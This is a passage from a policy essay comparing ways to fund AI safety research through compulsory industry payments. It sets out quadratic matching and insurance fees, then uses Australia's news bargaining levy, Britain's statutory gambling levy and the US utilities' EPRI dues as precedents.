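where c is its own gift. Rearranging this for each developer and adding the results shows that their values of v then sum to exactly 1. They stop when another dollar of research is worth a dollar to all of them together, which is the efficient amount for the group. The public's benefit counts only if something makes developers care about it. In Trout's plan, the insurance fee does that, because research that reduces the danger should lower what they pay.

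A developer that gives alone gets no match, so nobody giving can still be a stable outcome. A small initial government gift to each promising project would solve this.

### Collusion and capped budgets

Under the formula, a developer can profit by disguising who is giving. For example, splitting a $4 million gift among four affiliates turns it into $16 million. Trout calls this fraud and wants basic defences against it, such as rules that treat affiliates as one contributor.

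Reciprocal giving is harder to stop. Suppose two developers each have $2 million and a favourite project that is useless to the other. With quadratic matching, each project receives $2 million if each developer supports only its own, but $4 million if each developer gives $1 million to both. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (Pasquini, 2020) analyses a similar exchange in which each party gives only as long as the other does. In that example, a party gains from cheating only if it discounts the future by more than about 109% per round, so the arrangement would normally last.

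Frontier developers could easily keep up such an exchange because there are few of them. An outsider would also struggle to distinguish it from honest agreement that two projects are good. Kapelko relies on the small number of developers to make them follow the rules, but here the small number would make the rules easier to evade.

The government's bill can also grow very quickly. If ten developers each gave $10 million to one project, the project would be entitled to $1 billion, $900 million of it from the government. If the pool is too small, the government can scale down every match. But if it pays only half of each match, another dollar from one of the four developers brings in at most $1.50, so the giver just breaks even. If it pays less than half, the giver loses by giving, as before. Once the pool is exhausted, a larger match for one project also means less for the others.

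*Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (2022) considers a version in which projects receive money only from the matching pool, and the sponsor keeps the contributions, perhaps for the next round. Contributions then work more like paid votes on a fixed budget. This makes the government's cost predictable, but total funding for projects no longer rises when developers see more research worth doing.

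### Insurance charges as the source of the match

The insurance fee should reflect the danger of each training run. If a run has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the fee would be $1 billion. The government would estimate the damage and survey experts, including developers, on the probability, perhaps once a year. It would then fix the fee scale until the next survey, so the rate would be set in advance, but the total collected would depend on how many large models developers train.

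Developers have a reason to understate the risk. Trout would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. In theory, honesty is the best strategy for anyone who expects most others to be honest and has no other interest in the result. To remove this conflict of interest, the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's own fee. But the answers would still affect its competitors' fees, which gives the developer a reason to exaggerate the risk.

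The fee would depend heavily on the survey. If the estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.2%, the fee would double to $2 billion. As with Friedman's risk formula, there is no record of past disasters to check either figure against. Trout is confident in the theory but wants more tests of both the survey method and quadratic financing. The plan would include an expiry date or a gradual transfer of responsibility to developers.

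Insurance is an awkward source of research money. Money the government spends on research can't compensate victims, so taxpayers would have to cover more of a large claim. The income would also fall if experts became less worried. That drop makes sense if research has reduced the danger, but experts can also become more optimistic without good reason. An ordinary levy could pay for the same match without depending on expert opinion.

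Wherever the money comes from, quadratic financing would favour research that several developers already want. All four might support work on human feedback, which improves their products, and each dollar they gave would become four. A study of deceptive models with one backer would get no match, and one with no backer would get nothing. By Kapelko's reasoning, this could push the share of money that advances capabilities towards the critical level. The government could limit matching to areas that developers neglect, but somebody would then have to vet the projects, and Trout hopes to keep vetting to a minimum.

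## Payments for news in Australia: from negotiated deals to a charge

No one has put Kapelko's or Trout's designs into practice. Australia has tried both negotiated payments and a charge at a rate set by law, but to support journalism rather than AI safety. From 2021, Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook, negotiated payments to news publishers under a threat of arbitration. Meta stopped paying when its contracts expired in 2024. In August 2026 Parliament passed a charge on the largest platforms. They can reduce the charge by paying publishers, but can't avoid it by removing news from their services.

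### The 2021 code

The News Media Bargaining Code let the Treasurer designate a platform, which would then have to negotiate payment with eligible publishers. The Code itself set no price. If the two sides failed to agree, each would submit a final offer, and an arbitration panel would normally choose one of them. Suppose the panel thinks A$6 million a year is fair, the publisher asks for A$10 million and the platform offers A$4 million. The panel picks A$4 million because it is closer. If the publisher had asked for A$7 million, the panel would have picked that instead, so the method gives both sides a reason to make moderate offers.

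In February 2021, while the bill was still before Parliament, Facebook responded by blocking news in Australia for about a week. The block also affected the pages of health and emergency services. Facebook lifted it after the government agreed to amendments, one of which required the Treasurer, before designating a platform, to consider what the platform had already contributed to Australian journalism through commercial deals. A platform could therefore hope to avoid arbitration by signing enough deals with publishers of its own choosing. Platforms did avoid it this way, according to Mumbrella's *Google reneges on deals with small publishers*. No Treasurer appears to have designated a platform, so no arbitration panel ever had to pick an offer.

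The threat was never carried out, but the platforms paid for news while they believed it might be. State of Digital Publishing puts the deals at A$200 million to A$250 million a year. Henderson, an opposition senator, puts them at A$250 million or more in 2021. The contracts are confidential, so outsiders can't check either figure. Even the lower one, about US$140 million a year, is several times what the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project have raised between them since 2023.

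The platforms also chose whom to pay. Facebook refused to negotiate with the public broadcaster SBS and with The Conversation, a site that publishes articles by academics, although Google paid both. The Daily Aus, a youth news outlet, reports in *Tech giants face new News Bargaining Incentive levy* that it got no deal either. Twenty-four small publishers got the competition regulator's permission to bargain together as the Public Interest Publishers Alliance, and in 2022 Google agreed to pay them roughly A$3 million a year, which is less than 2% of the total and an average of A$125,000 each.

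### Why Meta could stop paying

When Meta declined to renew its deals in 2024, the government could have designated it under the code. But the code covered only platforms that carried news, so Meta could respond by removing news, and it was likely to do so. Meta had blocked news in Canada in 2023 after a similar law passed there, and the block was still in place in 2026, according to Thubron's *Australia gives Google, Meta, and TikTok a choice*.

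Meta has long argued that people do not come to Facebook for news. If dropping news would cost Meta A$10 million a year, it had no reason to pay more than that to keep it, whatever an arbitrator thought the journalism was worth. As Fearon argues, the side that loses less without an agreement has more bargaining power. Google had more to lose, because its search engine would be worse if it could not find news articles, and it kept paying many publishers.

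Delay also favoured the platforms, which saved money every month they went without a contract, while publishers still had to pay their journalists. The government announced the replacement for the code, the News Bargaining Incentive, in December 2024 and meant it to apply from January 2025, but Parliament took another 20 months to pass it. In August 2026 the assistant treasurer, Daniel Mulino, acknowledged that a number of platforms had been "holding off" on deals until they saw the final law (Australian Government, *Press conference, Canberra*). Announcing a rule long before it takes effect can therefore delay the voluntary payments it is meant to encourage.

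### A charge with a discount for deals

The incentive took effect on 27 August 2026 and applies from the 2025–26 financial year, according to the Australian tax office's *News bargaining incentive*. According to KPMG's *Australia* (2026), a corporate group is liable if it runs a social media service with more than 5 million monthly Australian users or a search service with more than 10 million, and earns more than A$250 million a year from advertising in Australia on those services. The government expects this to cover Google, Meta and TikTok, and LinkedIn if its advertising revenue is high enough.

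The charge is 2.75% of that advertising revenue. Each dollar a group pays to a news business reduces the charge by A$1.50, or by A$2 if the business is small or medium-sized. To get any reduction, the group must pay at least eight separate news businesses, and no single one can account for more than a quarter of the charge. The table shows the choices open to an invented platform with A$1 billion in Australian advertising revenue.

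| Platform's choice | Paid to publishers | Charge still due | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deals | – | A$27.5 million | A$27.5 million |
| A$10 million to eight larger publishers | A$10 million | A$12.5 million | A$22.5 million |
| Enough to clear the charge, all to larger publishers | A$18.3 million | – | A$18.3 million |
| Enough to clear the charge, all to smaller publishers | A$13.8 million | – | A$13.8 million |
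| A$18.3 million to only seven publishers | A$18.3 million | A$27.5 million | A$45.8 million |

Tax widens the gap because a company can deduct what it spends on deals from its taxable income, but not the charge. At Australia's 30% corporate rate, the A$18.3 million would cost a company with enough taxable profit A$12.8 million after tax, less than half the charge.

Platforms can no longer avoid paying by removing news, because the charge depends on advertising revenue, not on whether they show news. Johnson Winter Slattery's *Changes to Australia's news media bargaining laws* (2026) notes that payments to support the production of news count towards the discount, as do payments for showing it online, so a platform could earn the discount without showing any news. To avoid the charge entirely, a platform would have to give up most of its Australian users or advertising.

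The largest gap in the base is the exemption for AI chatbots that answer questions without searching the internet. Search engines that use AI to summarise their results are not exempt. If people move from search engines to chatbots, the charge will shrink, even though chatbots may also take readers from publishers. The government is dealing with AI companies' use of journalism separately, through copyright policy.

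### Who gains from a deal

Under the code, a platform that refused to pay lost only whatever news was worth to it. For the platform in the table, refusing now costs A$27.5 million a year, so it has reason to sign deals worth A$18.3 million even if news is worth nothing to it. The statute in effect sets how much a platform will spend, and the platform and publishers negotiate how to divide it.

This rule gives an individual publisher little leverage, because the platform needs eight partners and many more publishers want a contract. Four deals at the maximum size would offset the whole charge, and KPMG mentions no minimum size for the other four. A platform could therefore presumably satisfy the rule by making those four very small, unless the tax office treated them as avoidance. A publisher would have real leverage only if the platform had seven deals and could not find another partner before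 the deadline.

Publishers that don't reach a deal can still receive money from the charge, because the government passes on everything it collects. Ten percent is available for grants, including to the news agency Australian Associated Press. The rest goes to publishers according to how many editorial staff they employ, with extra weight for small, regional and minority outlets. Suppose the platform in the table already has deals with seven other publishers but still owes most of the charge. A large publisher with a fifth of the weighted staff is considering a A$4 million deal. The deal would take A$6 million off the charge, saving the platform A$2 million. The publisher would get A$4 million but lose about A$1.1 million from its share of the pool, assuming it could still claim a share after signing. The other recipients would lose A$4.9 million between them.

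Deals can therefore benefit each publisher that signs one while leaving publishers as a whole with less. At a rate of 2.5%, the government expected deals to bring the industry A$200 million to A$250 million a year, compared with A$350 million to A$400 million if every platform paid the charge instead. Raising the rate to 2.75% would increase the second estimate by a tenth. Before the bill passed, researchers at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) objected that large publishers with deals would also be among the first to receive the pooled money, and asked the government to end this "double-dipping".

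The discount gives up a lot of money to preserve negotiation. Mulino insists that the government doesn't want to raise any money and that commercial agreements are the ideal outcome. But the deals are estimated to be worth no more than those the code produced in 2021, before several years of inflation. The gain for publishers is that Meta cannot take the money away by dropping news.

### Haggling over the formula

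The terms changed until the day the bill passed. The April 2026 draft would have charged 2.25% of a platform's total Australian revenue. In early August the government narrowed the base to advertising and raised the rate to 2.5%, which it said would leave the total unchanged. In the last days before the vote, it agreed to 2.75% under pressure from the opposition, which feared that publishers would receive less than in 2021. The minimum number of deals rose from four to six and then to eight, according to *Australia's Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026), a paper by CCIA, an American technology industry association.

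Large publishers also won a change to the limit on how much of the charge one publisher could account for. *Labor retreats on tech levy after media backlash*, in Mediaweek, reports that the government raised the limit from a planned sixth to a quarter after they complained that it could lead to job losses for journalists. For the platform in the table, this raised the largest useful deal with a big publisher from about A$3.1 million to A$4.6 million. The interested parties bargained hard over the formula, as Fearon would predict for terms that may last. Parliament could still end the argument on a particular day by majority vote, while the negotiations under the code had no such end point.

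### First responses

Google's first known response was to end its deal with the Public Interest Publishers Alliance. Citing the new law, it told the alliance that payments would stop at the end of 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Neues Mediengesetz* (2026), a German-language report. A spokesperson said Google had agreements with 90 news companies and would sign no new ones. The publishers had expected the 2022 deal to last five years, but when Google ended it, it was a one-year contract that Google could end with 30 days' notice.

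This looks odd, because paying the A$3 million a year should cut Google's charge by up to A$6 million if the publishers qualify as small businesses. Perhaps Google's other deals already cover its whole charge, though it could then carry the surplus forward to later years. Google may also expect the law to change, or may not want to support a scheme it opposes. Google says the law gives it no incentive to make commercial deals, which is hard to reconcile with these figures unless some of its payments do not count. Whatever the reason, the default charge did not protect the small publishers that the double discount was supposed to help.

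It is too early to judge the scheme as a whole. The first returns are due by the end of December 2026, so nobody yet knows how much the charge will raise. For a company whose accounts follow the calendar year, the first charge seems to relate to 2025, which ended before the law passed, so a platform could hardly respond by signing deals for that year. Deals for 2026 must be final by 31 December, according to the Australian Government's *Support for Australian journalism passes parliament*, and that deadline is the first real test of whether Meta will return to negotiations.

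The platforms' other option is to get the law repealed. *Big tech companies will have to pay to publish Australian news content* (Kukolja, 2026) reports that the White House accused Australia of foreign extortion and that the US trade representative was already reviewing Australian digital rules for unfair practices. A Republican-linked group asked for a Section 301 investigation, which can lead to US tariffs in response to unfair trade. CCIA argues that the law breaches the US-Australia free-trade agreement because platforms must buy from Australian businesses to get relief from a tax. Mulino replies that the charge complies with the agreement and applies to platforms from any country, including the Chinese-owned TikTok.

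The threat of tariffs gives the platforms a new way to resist. Meta can no longer avoid the charge by removing news, but it may decide to pay for a year or two and wait for the US government to act. A research levy outside the United States would probably meet the same resistance, since most of the companies it charged would be American.

### Applying the idea to research

A default payment would likewise make refusing costly for an AI developer. Company C in the earlier example spent $6 billion a year on development. If it declines to join a voluntary fund, it pays nothing. If a law charged it 1% of that spending unless it contributed to an approved research foundation, declining would cost it $60 million, and it could not lower the bill by closing its safety team. A legislature could impose such a charge and still let the developers design the foundation.

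However, copying the Australian discount would be a mistake. If each dollar that C gave to researchers of its choice took $1.50 off the levy, C would clear its $60 million levy by giving $40 million, and research would lose $20 million. Australia accepts such a loss because it wants platforms and publishers to do business with each other. In safety research, private deals are often worse than the levy, because a developer can favour researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it. A credit of one dollar for each dollar given, limited to gifts to an independent fund, would preserve the total funding and prevent the developer from choosing the projects.

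Publishers also own articles that a platform may want to show, and they can try to withhold them or charge for them. Researchers whom a common fund pays to publish their results have nothing to withhold, so the code's forced price negotiations would make little sense for them. They would also have less political influence than Australia's largest media companies, which got the terms of the charge changed within weeks.

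The rule for sharing out the money doesn't transfer well to research either. Paying publishers by the number of journalists they employ suits a scheme meant to preserve journalists' jobs, and it leaves officials little room to favour friendly newspapers. A research fund that paid by headcount would reward institutes for hiring people whether or not their work was useful, so somebody would still have to choose which projects to fund.

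## Research on gambling harm in Britain: from donations to a statutory levy

Until 2025, Britain required each licensed gambling operator to give money for research, prevention or treatment of gambling harm, but let the operator decide how much to give and to whom. Australia similarly lets platforms choose which publishers to pay. In Britain, a statutory levy now sets the amounts, and public bodies choose the recipients. A fifth of the money goes to research, which may embarrass the companies paying for it, as AI safety research can.

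### One pound or one percent

Before the levy, the Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry, made a yearly contribution a condition of the operating licence but had no legal power to set its size, according to the UK government's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024). GambleAware, the charity that received most of the money, asked operators for at least 0.1% of their gross gambling yield (the stakes they take minus the winnings they pay out), but this was not binding. When ministers consulted on a levy in October 2023, they complained that some operators gave as little as £1 a year.

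Total donations grew substantially. LabourList's *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026), an opinion piece by a critic of the industry, puts funding at about £6 million a year around 2013. In 2022–23 GambleAware alone received about £47 million. The four largest operators, which had publicly committed to giving 1% of their yield, supplied the vast majority of donations.

This made the charity's income depend on a few promises. If each of the four had given £10 million and one had cut its gift to £1, GambleAware would have lost almost £10 million without anyone breaking a rule.

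The big operators may have donated generously partly because ministers could have forced them to pay. The Gambling Act 2005 gave ministers the power to impose a levy, which they left unused for 20 years. Like the Australian code's arbitration panel, this power could encourage payments without being used, although the operators also had reputations to protect.

### Who shaped the research

In 2024 the government reported "a perception" that the gambling industry had too much influence over where its donations went. It cited no study measuring this influence, but argued that the perception itself eroded trust in the services and affected the quality of research. It told Parliament that reliance on donations was "no longer fit for purpose" (UK Parliament's *Statutory gambling levy and stake limit for online slots* (2024)).

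Donors can influence research without changing its results by affecting which questions researchers ask. LabourList accuses bookmakers of using organisations they funded to promote "responsible gambling", which focuses on the behaviour of individual gamblers. An honest study of how to help people set spending limits can still leave out whether a slot game is too addictive to sell.

The funding figures make this kind of influence plausible. GambleAware spent about £9 million on research in 2022–23, whereas Britain's public research councils had awarded about £3 million for gambling research since 2019. A researcher who refused industry money had few other places to apply. A small number of researchers produced most British studies, though the government attributed this partly to the subject's low academic status.

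GambleAware maintained that it was independent and that operators had no say in what it commissioned. It had also, in its words, "long called for" the levy, even though compulsory funding threatened its own role. A charity that served its donors' interests would have had less reason to ask for that. But independent trustees could not completely remove the financial pressure, because an operator that disliked GambleAware's research could give to another approved organisation the following year.

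None of this shows how far donations changed the research. A fair test would compare the topics and findings of industry-funded and independently funded studies. It would also have to account for which researchers choose to accept industry funding, since those most critical of gambling companies are probably the least willing to take their money.

### How the levy sets each bill

*The Gambling Levy Regulations 2025* finally used the power in the 2005 act. The levy took effect on 6 April 2025, and operators must pay by 1 October each year. A minister told the House of Lords that operators that don't pay risk losing their licence (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

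Each operator pays a percentage of its yield from an earlier period, and the percentage depends on the type of licence. The table gives the main rates from the UK government's *Statutory gambling levy* and what each would cost a business with a yield of £50 million.

| Type of business | Rate | Levy on £50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Online gambling, gambling software | 1.1% | £550,000 |
| Casinos and betting shops | 0.5% | £250,000 |
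| Bingo halls, adult arcades, racecourse bookmakers | 0.2% | £100,000 |
| Family arcades, pool betting, gambling-machine suppliers | 0.1% | £50,000 |

Charity lotteries also pay 0.1%, but on what they keep after paying out prizes and giving to good causes. The National Lottery, which has its own legal framework, pays nothing.

Online companies pay the most, partly because some online products have higher rates of problem gambling and partly because the government considered that premises cost more to run, which is unrelated to harm. Public health groups objected that plenty of harmful gambling takes place in betting shops and casinos. New Zealand ties its rates more closely to harm, with a formula that takes into account how many people seek help for each type of gambling and what the government's programme costs. A similar formula for AI developers would need records of who was harmed and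 by what, which AI regulators don't yet have.

### A target of £100 million and a yield of £120 million

The government chose the British rates to meet a target of £90 million to £100 million a year. The regulator calculated that the rates in the 2023 consultation would raise only about £84 million, so ministers increased them slightly. They based the target on the cost of comparable services in other areas of health, and admitted that they lacked the evidence to calculate how much research, prevention and treatment Britain needed.

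The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, subject to final checks, according to *Gambling*, a minister's written answer to Parliament in December 2025 (Murray, 2025). That was about a fifth more than the top of the target range. Around 83% came from online and other remote licence holders (Murray, 2025).

No one had decided that the programmes needed the extra £20 million. If the government had instead divided a £100 million budget among operators, as New York will divide its regulator's costs, every bill would have been about a sixth lower. The fixed rate gave researchers more money, but it is hard to say whether they had a better use for it than the operators did.

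The levy has nonetheless made income much easier to predict. The whole industry's yield, including the exempt National Lottery, rose by 4.4% to £17.46 billion in 2025–26 (Dawson, 2026, *Britain’s gambling market grows to £17.46 billion in FY2026*). If the levy's base grew at the same rate, the second year would bring in about £125 million. The actual total for the October 2026 payments does not appear to be public yet.

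A charge can fall behind the costs it is meant to cover, as the Gambling Commission's licence fees did. Operators pay these fees separately from the levy, and the government had last reviewed them in 2021. By 2026 the Commission had run several annual deficits and was about to exhaust its reserves, so ministers raised the fees by 25% overall from October, according to Racing Post's *Industry warns of growing financial pressures*. A percentage levy needs fewer such increases in a growing industry, but its revenue would fall if people gambled less, even though some people already harmed would still need treatment.

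### What operators argued about

The 2023 consultation proposed charging the four largest operators 1% from the start because they had already promised to give that much. Everyone else would move up to the full rates over three years. Critics pointed out that this penalised the four for having volunteered. The government dropped the distinction, partly because a legal category of "largest four" would make little sense after a merger. An AI developer could reasonably worry that if it pledges 1% before any law exists, a later law may charge it that rate from the start while its rivals pay less at first.

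The government had planned to exempt operators with a yearly yield below £500,000, but found that this would exempt about 80% of licence holders. Thresholds of £250,000 and £100,000 would have exempted about as many. It decided to waive only bills of £10 or less, so an online operator starts paying at a yearly yield of about £909. Collecting such small sums is probably not worth the administrative work, but ministers thought it wrong for most of the industry to pay nothing. A government setting a levy on frontier AI developers would not face this choice, because there are few of them and nearly all are large.

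Businesses with several licences complained of double taxation. A casino that maintains its own gaming machines needs a separate licence for them, and under the first proposal it would have paid a higher rate on that licence than on its gambling. The government cut the rate for machine licences to 0.1%. It kept the rate for software suppliers at 1.1%, although the operators that buy their software also pay 1.1% on the yield it generates. An AI levy that charged both the developer of a model and the companies selling access to it would raise the same objection.

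The industry's remaining complaint is about the combined burden of recent tax rises, the levy and higher licence fees. The Betting and Gaming Council, its trade association, warns that these could lead to job losses and help illegal operators, who pay none of them. The levy is a small part of this burden. The duty on online casino games rose from 21% to 40% of operators' profits in April 2026, and that increase of 19 percentage points is more than 17 times the levy's highest rate.

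### Where the research money goes

Research gets 20% of the levy, prevention 30% and treatment 50%. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the body that oversees the public research councils, receives most of the research share, and the Gambling Commission commissions some studies for its own work as regulator. NHS England and the Scottish and Welsh governments are responsible for treatment. The two governments share the prevention money with the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities, part of the health department in England.

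The research budget for 2025–26 was £22.1 million, according to Innovate UK's *UK’s largest independent gambling harms research centre launches*. That is a little less than a fifth of £120 million, for unclear reasons, but well over twice what GambleAware spent on research in 2022–23. It has paid for 32 rapid evidence reviews, 19 research partnerships, four policy fellows and a national centre led by four universities. UKRI also plans to study how gambling and video games are converging, which concerns products as well as the people who use them. It is too soon to tell whether independent money has changed the balance of research.

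Money alone may not enlarge the field quickly. The government said that the amount available from the research councils had not been the main barrier to gambling research, because few academics were interested in the subject. Heather Wardle of the University of Glasgow, who leads the new centre, also led the workshops on prevention that the government commissioned while designing the levy. Her two roles illustrate how few senior people a new fund can call on, though they are not evidence of favouritism. Some respondents to the consultation feared that UKRI would overlook research by charities and grassroots groups.

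Under the levy, operators no longer choose the researchers, but they still hold the data on how their customers gamble. The government planned for UKRI to explore ways to "encourage data sharing" with the industry, but a company can still influence research by refusing to help with a study it dislikes. AI developers would have similar power over research that needs access to their unreleased models.

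### Government control

Ministers now have the discretion over research funding that donors used to have. The regulations set the levy rates but not how the proceeds are divided, so the government can change the 20% share for research without amending them. A board of officials from four departments and the Scottish and Welsh governments oversees the money, but the culture secretary and the Treasury make the final decisions.

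Gambling companies had asked for seats on the board and on an advisory group, and many respondents from outside the industry opposed giving them seats on the advisory group. The government's list of proposed advisers included clinicians, researchers and people with experience of gambling harm, but no operators. Excluding the industry did not guarantee independent experts a place, however. By December 2025 the government had renamed the advisory group the Delivery Group and described it as a working group of officials and the bodies that commission the work. It promised to involve people with experience of harm in some other way.

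The Department for Culture, Media and Sport is responsible for gambling policy, and LabourList accuses it of caring more about the health of gambling companies than that of their customers. Public health organisations had asked for the health department to have a larger role. A levy on AI developers would raise the same concern if the ministry that promotes the AI industry also chose which research to fund.

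The levy also replaces some money that would have reached the field anyway. It will cover England's 15 specialist clinics, which the NHS already funds at about £7 million a year. If the NHS spends that money on something else, that part of the levy pays for no additional gambling treatment.

Companies that broke gambling rules used to pay settlements that could fund research and local prevention. Yorkshire and the Humber, for example, received £800,000 in 2021 for a three-year programme. The Gambling Commission has decided to send such payments to the government's general account to avoid having a second funding system alongside the levy, as PressGiochi's *Il ricavato dei regulatory settlements sarà destinato al Fondo Consolidato* (2026) reports. The settlements are small compared with the levy's £120 million, so the net increase in funding is still large.

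### A year between two systems

The old duty to donate ended on 31 March 2025, according to the Gambling Commission's *Annual report 2024 to 2025*. The first levy payments were not due until October, and in England the new prevention grants and NHS commissioning of treatment were to start only in April 2026. GambleAware kept commissioning services in the meantime. Ministers had put the levy into law before deciding how to spend all of the money. In November 2024 they still had no organisation to run prevention, and Peacock (2025) updated Parliament on their plans less than two months before the levy began.

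GamCare, the largest charity treating gambling addiction, set aside £16 million to protect its services during the change to the levy, according to SBC News' *GamCare banks £16m buffer to protect frontline services under levy transition* (2026). The charity thought it needed a large reserve against a reform meant to make funding secure, though this does not mean that patients lost help. In August 2026, *The fragility of gambling recovery care* (Storer, 2026) still called the national support network "delicate".

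Smaller charities could not protect themselves in this way. LabourList reports that the health department's prevention fund turned down some newer, independent charities on unspecified eligibility or due diligence grounds, while accepting older ones with healthy reserves from years of industry funding. If that is right, past donations from gambling companies influenced which charities received the supposedly independent money. The article is openly partisan and omits the government's side. Funders also have good reason to check whether a charity is financially sound.

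The fund added seven more groups on 6 November 2026, bringing the total to 40 (Tupikova, 2026, *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund*). One was Gambling with Lives, a charity founded by families bereaved by gambling-related suicide. The additions came seven months after the grants were due to start, which is a long time for a small organisation to wait.

Scotland allocated £7.9 million to prevention and treatment, including just over £1 million for the RCA Trust, a charity that already ran treatment services there (Scottish Government's *Reducing gambling harms*). This is about 8% of the British money for those purposes, close to Scotland's share of the population. The UK government divided the treatment money using the Barnett formula, its usual method for adjusting the Scottish and Welsh budgets, so the three governments did not have to negotiate separately over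 need.

The government plans to review the levy by 2030, including how it divides the money. Respondents to the consultation split almost evenly over whether to review it every five years, and most opponents wanted a review every three years. By 2030, operators will know exactly what each rate costs them and will presumably lobby for lower rates. Under the government's plan, though, the levy continues even if the review runs late, so operators cannot stop paying by delaying the review.

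## Electricity and gas research in the United States: dues by formula and a surcharge

In 1972, two American senators wanted to tax electricity to pay for research, but agreed to give electricity companies a year to organise their own. This threat was more urgent than that of the British gambling levy, which ministers could have imposed for 20 years before they did. The companies founded the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and paid it dues according to a formula. From 1978, federal regulators approved a small surcharge on gas to fund the Gas Research Institute. Both institutes ran into trouble once the companies that paid them, or collected money for them, had to compete.

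### A year to avoid a tax

Two advocates first proposed joint research to electrical engineers in 1954. The chairman of the Federal Power Commission, which regulated the industry, took up the idea in 1963, and a blackout across the Northeast in 1965 brought public criticism. By the early 1970s the industry's Electric Research Council was still spending only $7 million to $10 million a year, according to EPRI Journal's *Perceptions of EPRI* (1978). The council's own study recommended spending $30 billion over three decades, some of which might come from the government.

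Senators Warren Magnuson and Ernest Hollings proposed a federal research agency funded by a tax on each kilowatt-hour. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Energy research and development* (1972) contains the hearings of 15 and 16 March 1972. Shearon Harris, president of the main association of investor-owned utilities, asked the senators for time, and they gave him a year. He promised that if the industry failed, he would come back and support their bill. He could then warn other chief executives that they had a year to make research "an industry-managed undertaking".

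EPRI's first president, the engineer Chauncey Starr, started work on 1 January 1973. The threat of federal action continued. The U.S. Congress's *Energy research and development II* lists Starr, Harris and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader as witnesses at a 1973 hearing on another bill for a federal power research programme. Starr was EPRI's only employee when he appeared before the Senate early that year, and some people thought the institute was a sham.

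By 1978 it had a staff of nearly 420 and a budget of about $220 million, at least 22 times what the council had spent. Consumer prices had risen by a little over half since 1972, so the real increase was more than tenfold. But the budget was only about a fifth of the yearly average that the council's study had called for.

The timing is good evidence that the threat of a tax mattered. After nearly two decades of argument, the industry had only a small programme, and it created a large one when faced with a tax bill with a deadline. Harris called the work "obviously needed" but also recalled that very few utility executives saw the value of a coordinated long-term effort. EPRI (1981) later described itself as both the result of an industry study and an alternative to the Senate's tax.

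But most of this history comes from EPRI. Its magazine collected the founders' memories five years later, and the account in the National Academies' *Prioritization and Decision Making In Technology Development* relies on interviews with EPRI managers. The founders had reason to make their achievement look difficult, and none of these sources can show what utilities would have done without the bill.

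### Why the utilities could afford to agree

In autumn 1971 the national association of state utility regulators also endorsed the research plan and opened the way for utilities to cover its cost through their rates. Most utilities were monopolies in their own areas, so their customers could not switch to a supplier that paid no dues. A chief executive could therefore join without expecting to lose sales or much profit.

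This helps explain how so many organisations could agree. Harris sought support from 183 investor-owned companies, 900 cooperatives and 3,000 public power organisations, while bargaining theory offers much hope of agreement only among a handful. He didn't need all of them to join, because a small share of them owned most of the country's generating capacity. In 1981 EPRI's 650 sponsors were about 16% of these organisations but owned about 70% of that capacity.

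Utilities could presumably have passed a tax on to customers too. The bigger difference for them was control, because a federal agency would have run the research under the Senate plan. EPRI's board consisted largely of utility chief executives, and engineers from member companies advised on projects at every level. Starr said the board never asked him to "hold back technical results", which is reassuring, though he said it to the institute's own magazine.

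EPRI therefore shows that a credible threat can persuade companies to pay according to a rule when their customers bear most of the cost and the companies keep control. It doesn't show whether the same threat would work on companies that had to pay out of their own profits.

### The dues formula

According to the National Academies, the formula took into account a utility's number of customers, generation and revenue. The board set the formula and the total budget. The National Academies do not give the rates or the weight of each measure. With equal weights and a $220 million budget, a utility with 3% of the members' customers, 2% of their generation and 1% of their revenue would have owed 2% of the budget, or $4.4 million.

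Members got access to all the results and could serve on the committees. Under the full formula, a member could not pay only for the projects it liked, so long-term work did not need a separate sponsor. At the peak, members owned about 90% of American generating capacity.

Even with the formula, EPRI expected members to resist a significant increase in dues years before the industry opened to competition (EPRI Journal, 1984). Federal agencies and equipment manufacturers were cutting their own research, so demand for EPRI's money grew just as its members became less willing to pay more.

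| Date | EPRI's yearly funding | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s, before EPRI | $7 million to $10 million | Electric Research Council |
| 1978 | About $220 million | – |
| 1982 | $270 million | 650 sponsors in 1981, about 70% of capacity |
| 1994 | $424 million in 1995 dollars | – |
| 1996 | $300 million in 1995 dollars | 12 of 80 companies surveyed had left since 1994 |

### When the members became competitors

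Congress opened the wholesale electricity market to more competition in 1992. In 1996 federal regulators required utilities to let other power producers use their transmission lines. State regulators would no longer guarantee that a utility could recover its research costs, because a customer might buy from a cheaper supplier.

GAO's *Electric Utility Restructuring* (1998) reports that EPRI's income fell by 29% in two years. GAO, the audit and investigative agency of Congress, contacted 80 companies and found that 12 had left EPRI between 1994 and 1996. Most of the others paid less. If the 80 were typical and those that left were of average size, the remaining members cut their payments by about 17%.

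Customers in most states could not yet choose their supplier. Even by March 1998, retail choice was only beginning in the states that had adopted it. Utilities were cutting costs in advance, so the expectation of competition alone weakened the rule.

Contributions to EPRI fell partly because utilities were cutting research in general. Utilities' total spending on research fell by 33% between 1993 and 1996, or about 12% a year, while contributions to EPRI fell by about 16% a year from 1994 to 1996. The two figures may not cover quite the same companies, but they suggest that most of the decline was part of the general cut and that shared research was cut somewhat more than the rest. Research managers also told GAO that they were moving money from joint and long-term projects to private ones with a quick return.

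EPRI responded by letting members choose which projects to pay for instead of contributing to one common fund. By 1997 its board was approving a menu of projects, but each went ahead only if enough companies bought a share, so staff had to find backers for each one. Companies that did not pay for a project could not see its results. Only about 10% of members still supported all or most of the programme.

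Each company's share of a project cost more when fewer companies funded it. Suppose a $2 million project has 20 equal backers, each paying $100,000. If ten withdraw, the other ten must each pay $200,000 or abandon the project. Under the old formula, a member could not reduce its bill by dropping one project.

The menu had advantages. In the 1980s, only about 10% of the results in some areas had come into wide use within three to five years. Companies that had paid for a particular project were more likely to use the results. EPRI also promised them results at a fixed price and on a fixed schedule, so its staff watched contractors more closely.

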